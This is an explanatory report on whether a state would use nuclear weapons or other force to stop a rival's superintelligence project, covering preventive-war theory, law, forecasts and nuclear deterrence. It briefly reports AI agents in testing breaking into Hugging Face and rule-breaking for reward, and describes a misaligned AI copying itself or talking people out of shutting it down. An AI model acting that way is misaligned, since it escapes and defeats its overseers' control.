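# Would a state use weapons of mass destruction to stop a rival's superintelligence project, and what else could it do?

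## The question and its basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several American companies say they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all of these tasks. A small body of work in strategic studies now covers how a rival government would react if it believed one of these companies was close to succeeding. Force is one possible reaction, and the governments with the strongest reasons to consider it have nuclear weapons.

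The question concerns a nuclear-armed state whose intelligence services report that a rival may be months away from superintelligence. The state's own best AI systems are well behind. We call the rival the leading state and the worried government the trailing state.

The trailing state might fear domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that a country that alone had very powerful AI might design new offensive or defensive weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks, or interfere in other countries' politics through expertly made influence campaigns. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the holder uses that lead to threaten another country's survival. They think it far from clear that AI can deliver an advantage this large,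 since the holder would still have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes, and it may believe the worst. Promises will not easily reassure it, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later (the commitment problem).

The trailing state might also fear an AI that nobody controls. Developers have no reliable way to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could do great harm without being hostile, for instance by consuming resources people need while pursuing some other aim. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

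These fears lead to different aims. A government that fears only domination might be content to catch up or to own a copy of the same system, while one that fears loss of control wants nobody, itself included, to build superintelligence. The leading state may share that second fear, but a government that holds it might still use force. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that goes ahead anyway, and its accompanying notes allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort once diplomacy has failed.

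Before resorting to airstrikes, the trailing state could negotiate limits, restrict the leading state's supply of chips, speed up its own research, or steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). It could also sabotage the project covertly or attack it over computer networks. Bombing the data centres with conventional weapons would be a much larger step, and using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would be larger still.

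### Terms for the technology and for coercion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is more capable still, and Rendall and colleagues say it may be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues measure it against the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.

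Much of the work on preventive attack concerns AGI. For example, Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The gap between AGI and superintelligence may be short. An AGI could do AI research, and its improved successors could do it better still, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. A trailing state that waits for proof of superintelligence may therefore act too late, so AGI is more likely to prompt a decision about whether to attack.

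Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Most governments have renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so the debate about AI mostly concerns nuclear weapons.

Counterproliferation is action to stop, delay or destroy another state's effort to obtain a dangerous weapon or technology. The word comes from the nuclear field and fits AI imperfectly, since private companies build the leading systems and sell them for ordinary work. A rival may not care about that difference. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

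Deterrence means discouraging an act by threat. A trailing state uses deterrence by punishment if it threatens to make the leading state suffer for building superintelligence, for example by striking its military bases or its economy. Threatening to make the project itself fail, so that the time and money spent on it are wasted, is deterrence by denial. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal for stabilising an AI race, relies on denial. Under MAIM, each power holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance.

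Compellence is the use of threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word in the 1960s, thought it was usually harder than deterrence, partly because a state that gives in has to do so visibly. The leading AI projects are already running, so a demand to shut one down is compellence.

### Prevention, preemption and the law

A preemptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel's government expected war very soon, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. A preventive attack aims to stop a danger expected later, while the attacker is still strong enough to act. The usual example is Israel's bombing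 of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The Israeli government feared that the reactor might one day help Iraq make nuclear weapons, though Iraq was not about to attack Israel.

International law leaves some room for preemption and almost none for prevention. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* traces this exception to the San Francisco conference of 1945, where middle-ranking states were unwilling to give up the right. Some lawyers read Article 51 literally, to mean that a state must wait until it is attacked. But the London institute Chatham House (2005) describes the view that a state may also act to avert an imminent attack as "widely, though not universally,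 accepted".

Imminence matters so much because outsiders can check it, at least afterwards. A state that strikes preemptively bears the burden of proving that the attack it faced was real and imminent, according to the Stanley Center, an American foundation concerned with international security. If later events show otherwise, the state can be held to account, if only politically. Outsiders can check much less after a preventive attack, because the attack was meant to keep the feared danger from ever arising. The attacker is also, in effect, the only judge of whether there was a threat. *When is it right to fight?*, by a member of the high-level panel that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2003, makes this objection and quotes Annan's warning that a unilateral right to act would be "a fundamental challenge to the principles" on which world peace had rested.

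Legal terms can be confusing here. The Oxford Handbook chapter *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* uses "anticipatory" for self-defence against an imminent attack and "pre-emptive" for self-defence against a slightly more distant danger, where the enemy has begun a tangible course of action that will shortly evolve into an attack. A trailing state's lawyers would probably claim pre-emptive self-defence, arguing that the last weeks of training a superintelligence are such a course of action.

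The self-defence argument looks weak. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the trailing state would need evidence both that the system would work and that the leading state meant to use it against them. It would end up relying on the size of the danger. Senaratne and Mahingoda, writing about Israel and Iran, argue that states have already stretched self-defence a long way towards prevention. They cite Israel's "Begin Doctrine", named after the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid, and the American "Bush Doctrine".

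A government that fears a more distant danger can still ask the Security Council to authorise force. But the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto, so the Council will not authorise an attack on any of them. A preventive strike on a superintelligence project in the United States or China would therefore almost certainly be illegal. Illegality would increase the political damage to the attacker, but it would not rule out a strike. The Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, but by then the raid had already destroyed the reactor.

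### Three separate questions

To ask whether a state "would use WMD" against a superintelligence project is to run together three questions that have different answers:

- Would the trailing state deliberately use a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon against the project or the country that hosts it?
- Would it threaten to do so, hoping that the leading state would stop?
- Could a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a data centre, grow into a nuclear war?

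A state would deliberately use weapons of mass destruction only if it preferred them to every alternative. A data centre is a large building in a fixed place that conventional bombs can wreck, so a government would need some further reason to use nuclear weapons. If it attacked the United States or China, that country could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

A government can threaten an attack more readily than launch one, because it hopes never to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. That crisis is good evidence that governments will make threats and run risks over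 a shift in power, but it ended without nuclear use, so it is much weaker evidence that they would fire first.

Escalation can lead to nuclear war even if no government decided on one at the start. A government might order a limited strike knowing that the conflict could grow, and then lose control of it. Patell and Guest refer to this route when they suggest that adversaries could consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to avert an existential threat to their sovereignty. It is much easier to accept some chance of nuclear war than to choose to start one, so a low probability of deliberate use does not imply a low probability of nuclear war.

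### Why the question is live in December 2026

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts have moved sharply earlier. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

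The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI therefore sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Simple extrapolations from the new data put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

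All this rests heavily on one company's data. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute (the chips and data centres used to train AI) as the explanation, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. A superhuman AI researcher would make an intelligence explosion possible, but would not yet be a superintelligence.

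Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. For comparison, the 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

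Who has heard these forecasts matters a good deal to a decision to attack, and people in both countries have heard them. The Chinese report appeared within two days. A week later Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told readers of Nextgov, a news site for US government technology staff, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. However, a trailing state has less reason to bomb a system it expects to steal, and Lifland and colleagues forecast that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model weights too.

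Discussion of force in Washington has also become more open. In early September 2026 Jacob Stokes, whose CNAS report had urged an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres. He acknowledged that such strikes could drag both countries into full-scale war, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告* (2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the region and the American mainland. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, but together they described how a strike with conventional weapons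 could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

### Which states have both motive and means

The United States and China run the leading AI projects and both have nuclear weapons. American developers are some months ahead, so China is more likely to be the trailing state, although the roles could reverse and Stokes was planning for a Chinese breakthrough. It is unclear how hard China is trying. The CNAS report finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues see no sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. A state can fear domination even if it isn't racing, so this does little to remove China's motive for stopping a rival's project.

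Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but no AI project near the front, so it could only be a trailing state. If the United States or China built a superintelligence, Russia would have little hope of catching up. Of the other nuclear powers, Britain and France are American allies, while India, Pakistan and Israel built their much smaller arsenals with regional enemies in mind. North Korea fits neither group, because it is hostile to the United States and has tested missiles with the range to reach it.

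## Why a state might attack before its rival succeeds

War between nuclear powers would be ruinous, so it is not obvious why a government would start one over a rival's AI project when it could negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon asked this question about war in general in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states in a dispute could in principle estimate how a war between them would end, agree on something close to that outcome, and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. Fearon gave reasons why sensible governments might still fail to do this. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength best and has a motive to exaggerate it, so the two may disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem. Both sides may know of a deal they prefer to war, but one cannot assure the other that it will keep its word.

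Preventive war is the standard example of a commitment problem. A declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The rival can promise generous terms, but nothing will force it to honour them later. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several causes of war that scholars had treated as separate. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. This can happen even if neither side has secrets from the other.

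Applied to superintelligence, the argument has four premises:

- Power is about to shift sharply towards the leading state.
- The leading state cannot bind itself not to exploit its new power.
- The trailing state would do better by attacking now than by fighting or giving way later.
- The trailing state's government believes all of this.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a good worth 1 per period, such as influence over a region. Each government values a benefit in the next period at 90% of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.9). A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

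If the trailing state attacks now, it expects to get 0.4 per period after the costs of fighting, or 4 in total. If it waits, the leading state can offer it at most the whole good for the current period, worth 1. After that, the leading state has superintelligence and concedes only 0.2 per period, because the trailing state could win no more than that by fighting. Those later payments are worth 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, which is less than 4, so the trailing state attacks.

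| Trailing state's choice | This period | Each later period | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, without nuclear retaliation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Attack, with nuclear retaliation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both states could do better than war. Suppose war would also leave the leading state with 0.4 per period, with the remaining 0.2 lost in the fighting. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, compared with 4 from war. But once the leading state has its superintelligence, it can cut the trailing state's share from 0.5 to 0.2 at no risk. The trailing state can foresee this, so it does not accept the even split.

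If the leading state would retaliate with nuclear weapons, war might be worth only 0.1 per period to the trailing state, or 1 in total. The trailing state then waits, even though it will lose as much from its decline as before. It would attack only if war were worth more than 0.28 per period. If its own nuclear arsenal would still protect it after the shift, its later share would be higher than 0.2, which makes waiting even more attractive.

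The choice also depends on how likely the trailing state thinks the shift is. Suppose it gives the shift a probability *p* and expects to keep getting 0.4 per period otherwise. Waiting is then worth up to 4.6 − 1.8*p*, and war without retaliation is the better choice only if *p* is above one third, so a government that is confident enough that superintelligence is hype would not attack.

### Why promises are weak

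The calculation assumes that the leading state cannot make binding promises. Real governments have ways of making promises more believable, and Patell and Guest review them for the case where the United States leads. They call the first of the two general difficulties they find the power shift problem. Other countries can still constrain the United States now, so anything it does to show good intentions is poor evidence of what it would do if they could not. Penalties lose their force in the same way, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

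They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. In models of signalling, a state's character usually stays fixed, so a state that proves it is peaceful will remain peaceful. But governments change, and so do the people in them. A rival might believe what the current president says about restraint and still worry about the next president, or about how overwhelming power might change the current one.

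The usual ways of signaling restraint therefore work less well. The embarrassment of breaking a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty may not be enough to hold a president to it. American voters may not punish a president who gains by breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. Spending a lot of money to demonstrate goodwill does not help much either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from getting through the dangerous period without being attacked, so it would spend at least as much. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its promise, but the amount would have to be larger than the gains from domination, and it is hard to think of an asset that large.

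Still, they describe this as the most demanding case. A real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The adversary might also expect to catch up eventually. The promise then only has to make it somewhat more confident and last until the situation changes. In the calculation, a modest rise in the share the trailing state expects later can be enough. If it got the whole good now and expected a third of it later, instead of a fifth, it would be indifferent between waiting and war.

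### When Burdette and Demelash expect an attack

Burdette and Demelash made the most systematic attempt to apply this theory to AI in a working paper that RAND, an American research organisation, later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI rather than trying to forecast it, and use four variables to examine how it would affect the incentives for war. Clark (2025) quotes their list of variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

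**The expected shift in power.** Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if political leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through an economy and its armed forces, as most technologies have, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to fear a permanent disadvantage. Clark gives recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, as an example of something that could change this.

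**How well an attack would work.** A preventive attack makes sense only if it prevents the decline. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to build another, so an attack may only delay the decline. Using the illustrative numbers, suppose an attack holds the trailing state's share at 0.4 per period until the shift happens anyway and the share falls to 0.2. The attack beats waiting only if it holds the share at 0.4 for at least five periods, which means delaying the shift by at least four. If a period is a year, that is a long delay to expect from a strike on buildings, though the delay would be worth more if the trailing state built its own superintelligence during it.

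An attack would use up resources and risk retaliation and a general war. Burdette and Demelash recommend making an attack more demanding and risky, and less likely to succeed, by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for AI development. This advice assumes that AGI depends on very large computing sites. If a cheaper method works, there may be few targets worth hitting.

**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government that expects to fight its rival eventually has less to lose by attacking, because it doesn't expect peace to last anyway. Burdette and Demelash also include governments that expect a stronger rival to make excessive demands, even if they don't foresee an invasion. China would probably be more inclined than France to see conflict with the United States as inevitable, even if both expected the same shift in power.

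The danger of an attack is greatest when a government believes that a shift in power would be decisive and irreversible, that its enemies are committed to destroying it, and that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that might destroy it anyway. Burdette and Demelash think such a government might gamble on war. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, because the more hostile and powerful the enemy is, the harder it is to believe that it would not retaliate against a limited attack.

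After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the likelier attacker is the state that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it. They do not explain why in their abstract, but the variables suggest a reason. A state with AGI knows that the technology works, and it may have new weapons that make an attack cheaper and more effective. A trailing state would have to attack a stronger rival based on a prediction about what that rival's laboratory will achieve.

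That finding suggests that the danger comes from the leading state as well as the trailing one. If China were about to build AGI first, then under the theory the United States would have reasons to attack beforehand and China would have reasons to attack afterwards. Patell and Guest put Burdette's work at the low end of published estimates of the risk and the MAIM proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end.

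### Fear that the rival will lose control

A trailing state may fear both that its rival will use superintelligence to dominate it and that the superintelligence might escape human oversight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use both fears in their argument. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their warning about the second, though it argues for mutual restraint instead of their strategy of threatened sabotage.

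Loss of control is a different problem from domination because the rival's intentions hardly matter. Suppose, using the earlier illustrative numbers, that the leading state is friendly and would share the good equally for ever. Waiting is then worth 5 to the trailing state, compared with 4 for a war without nuclear retaliation. But the project might also end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. If the trailing state puts the chance of that above 20%, it prefers war, even against a country it trusts. If it expects nuclear retaliation, so that war is worth only 1, the chance has to be above 80%. Both figures favour attacking, because they assume that one attack removes the danger permanently.

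Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent, since afterwards it could copy itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off. Experts disagree about whether anyone would notice the misalignment in time. A government that took this argument seriously could not wait for proof of misalignment, and would have to attack while the system still appeared to be working well.

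A foreign government worried that the United States would lose control of a superintelligence could point to some evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident when they write that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. A government that believed this would have little reason to rely on American caution.

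The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI should, in one respect, be easier to settle by talking than the fear that it will use the AI to dominate others. A leading state that wants to dominate others gains from deceiving them, but no government gains from losing control of its own AI. If the trailing state had good evidence of danger, the leading state would want to see it. Talks could still fail if the two governments looked at the same evidence and disagreed about the size of the risk, or if the leading state thought the risk was worth taking. Bombing the leading state's data centres would also be of little use if another country then built an AI it could not control.

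For now this motive is probably weak. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They point out that such complacency makes preventive war less likely but an AI disaster more likely.

### Whether the shift would be large, sudden and visible

Most people who expect AGI to matter expect it to change the balance of power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review of about 300 sources that AGI could fundamentally alter the distribution of economic and military power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

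Inventing faster would not immediately give a state a decisive advantage. The CNAS report stresses that a state with AGI would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Armies would then have to buy the resulting weapons and learn to use them. In a chapter for the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon doubts that AGI would end the vulnerability of nuclear powers to each other. If he is right, even the worst outcome for a nuclear-armed state that falls behind would be considerably better than conquest.

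Whether the shift would be sudden depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It treats AI development as a continuous process that competitors can copy, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of twelve to fourteen. In ordinary conditions, a lead that short would not be worth a war. But if AI began to make AI research several times faster, a two-month lead could leave one side with a much more capable system.

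It is also unclear how much the trailing state could see. According to the CNAS report, AGI may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable", in which case there would be no particular day when the state had to decide. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American progress closely, because China has capable spies and the American projects are unlikely to keep them out. IAPS infers that China's beliefs about the danger will correspond closely to the actual danger. That seems right for technical facts such as the size of a training run. It is less convincing for the more important question of what the finished system would let the United States do, since the Americans may not know that themselves.

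The leading state may not know that it leads. Rendall and colleagues observe that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A secret project might be ahead, and a government might enter a crisis without knowing that the other side had already compromised its networks. Each side could therefore believe that it would win, so Fearon's private-information problem could also arise. A leading state that thinks it is level with its rival will also see no need to reassure anyone.

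It is unclear whether this uncertainty makes an attack more or less likely. According to the abstract of a study of preventive action, reprinted in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the illustrative calculation, a lower *p* makes waiting better for a government that weighs probabilities, but a government that plans for the worst case, as defence ministries often do, has more reason to attack.

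### Ambiguity or speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagree about which feature of the race is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is ambiguity, and that the risk is highest in a long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot distinguish defensive from offensive measures assume the worst. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to assess than nuclear forces were, because there are no missiles to count and private companies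 do most of the work.

Kreps concludes that a faster race, run in the open, could be safer than a slow and secretive one. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating how a crisis might develop and warning governments about consequences they had missed. Her argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that there is enough transparency for governments to follow each other's progress through published evaluations, computing footprints and similar signs. She admits that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up may fall behind one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy.

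Brundage thinks the danger comes from the speed of AI progress. He predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. One crisis he expects from such a pace is a "preemptive war" (a preventive war in the terms used here), meaning an attack to stop another state from reaching an intolerable AI capability. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, talking to each other's militaries and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to strike, even on incomplete information.

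The two are partly discussing different causes of war. Kreps's remedy reduces private information, so that both governments can see who is ahead and are less likely to fight because of a mistake. It does not address the commitment problem. In the illustrative calculation, both states know everything, and the trailing state attacks because it knows what will happen if it waits. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most willing to risk war if it had clear evidence that a rival had started an intelligence explosion.

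The commitment problem depends on how fast power shifts. A loss of power that causes a war when it comes all at once may not cause one when it comes gradually, because the leading state can offset a gradual loss with concessions in each period. Suppose the trailing state's prospects in war fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per period as before, but over ten periods instead of one. War is worth 4 to the trailing state at the start and 3.8 one period later, which is 3.42 in today's terms. The leading state can make up the difference by conceding 0.58 of the good in the current period, and slightly less in each period that follows. The trailing state then never has a reason to attack, although it ends up just as weak.

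This makes Brundage's case stronger for a race to superintelligence, where people fear a sudden shift. Forecasts do not settle which of them is right about timing. Lifland and colleagues are close to Brundage's date, while Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier, which is later than Brundage expects but mostly sooner than Kreps does. The transparency Kreps describes would still be useful, particularly if it showed that a rumoured breakthrough was not real, but it would bring the same benefit in a slower race. The collection's editors leave open whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely.

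### What American and Chinese leaders believe

The argument fails if governments do not believe its premises, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection. A government that considers AGI a marketing term will not go to war over it, however dangerous it really is. Mueller also notes that the fear that a rival would soon be able to launch a disarming first strike could prompt an attack, even if AGI could never make such a strike possible.

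Policymakers in Washington have heard many times that superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of this idea's spread to key Biden administration officials, who grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the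 victim could not strike back in kind.

American policy has not consistently matched President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the next few months would decide the balance of power would presumably not let its rival buy the chips.

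The evidence on China is more mixed. The CNAS report considers four interpretations of Beijing's approach and describes it as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Other writers lean clearly towards the view that China is not racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees that Chinese companies have different goals. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Another group expects AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and doubts that larger language models will lead to it.

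The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, disagrees. It argues that AGI is now part of China's plans for modernisation, that local governments began to adopt AGI initiatives in 2020, and that the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets linked to AGI. On this reading, the party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption. Translation may explain some of the disagreement. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a policy document that uses it may be about useful chatbots. Company founders are less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek, for example, has said that AGI is his goal.

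China's actions are better evidence of its views than the words it uses. At an event in Washington in spring 2025, an audience member asked why the American lead had not already been more destabilising, given what the leading companies were saying about their technology. He said that if he were Xi Jinping, he would find that lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that the panel largely left the question unanswered. The simplest explanation is that Xi did not believe the companies. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves.

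This makes a Chinese attack on an American project unlikely at present, though beliefs could change much faster than arsenals. China's scepticism rests partly on doubts about language models, which further progress could remove in a few months. American rhetoric could also weaken it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous, since if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has reason to stop the race. American officials who tell Congress that AGI will decide the balance of power are also giving China a reason to stop the American project. For now, the belief that AGI will be decisive is stronger in Washington than in Beijing, so a sudden Chinese lead would be more likely to provoke a preventive attack than the American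 lead has been.

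## Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

A trailing state's nuclear weapons would still protect it from a rival with superintelligence if it kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The rival might outproduce it and defeat its army abroad, but would not dare to invade it. If the trailing state lost that capability, the rival could threaten it with nuclear attack without fearing nuclear retaliation.

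In the earlier illustrative example with nuclear retaliation, war was worth 1 to the trailing state and waiting was worth up to 2.8. If the state instead expects to lose its deterrent and get nothing later, waiting is also worth at most 1, so the prospect of retaliation no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most disputes while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. The most detailed argument that AI will not bring a strategic monopoly is Fearon's chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

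Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that such attacks were already becoming easier. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them. More accurate missiles have made silos easier to destroy, and better sensors are making hidden weapons easier to find. By their estimate, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017. Silos are therefore the least secure part of a modern arsenal, and the debate about AI mostly concerns mobile weapons.

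### Finding submarines

Ballistic-missile submarines can stay hidden under the ocean for months. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could create a "transparent ocean" where submarines can no longer hide. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how an AI might detect a submarine from very faint signs, such as small changes in water temperature or the swirls in its wake. Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises him as claiming that superintelligent AIs would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

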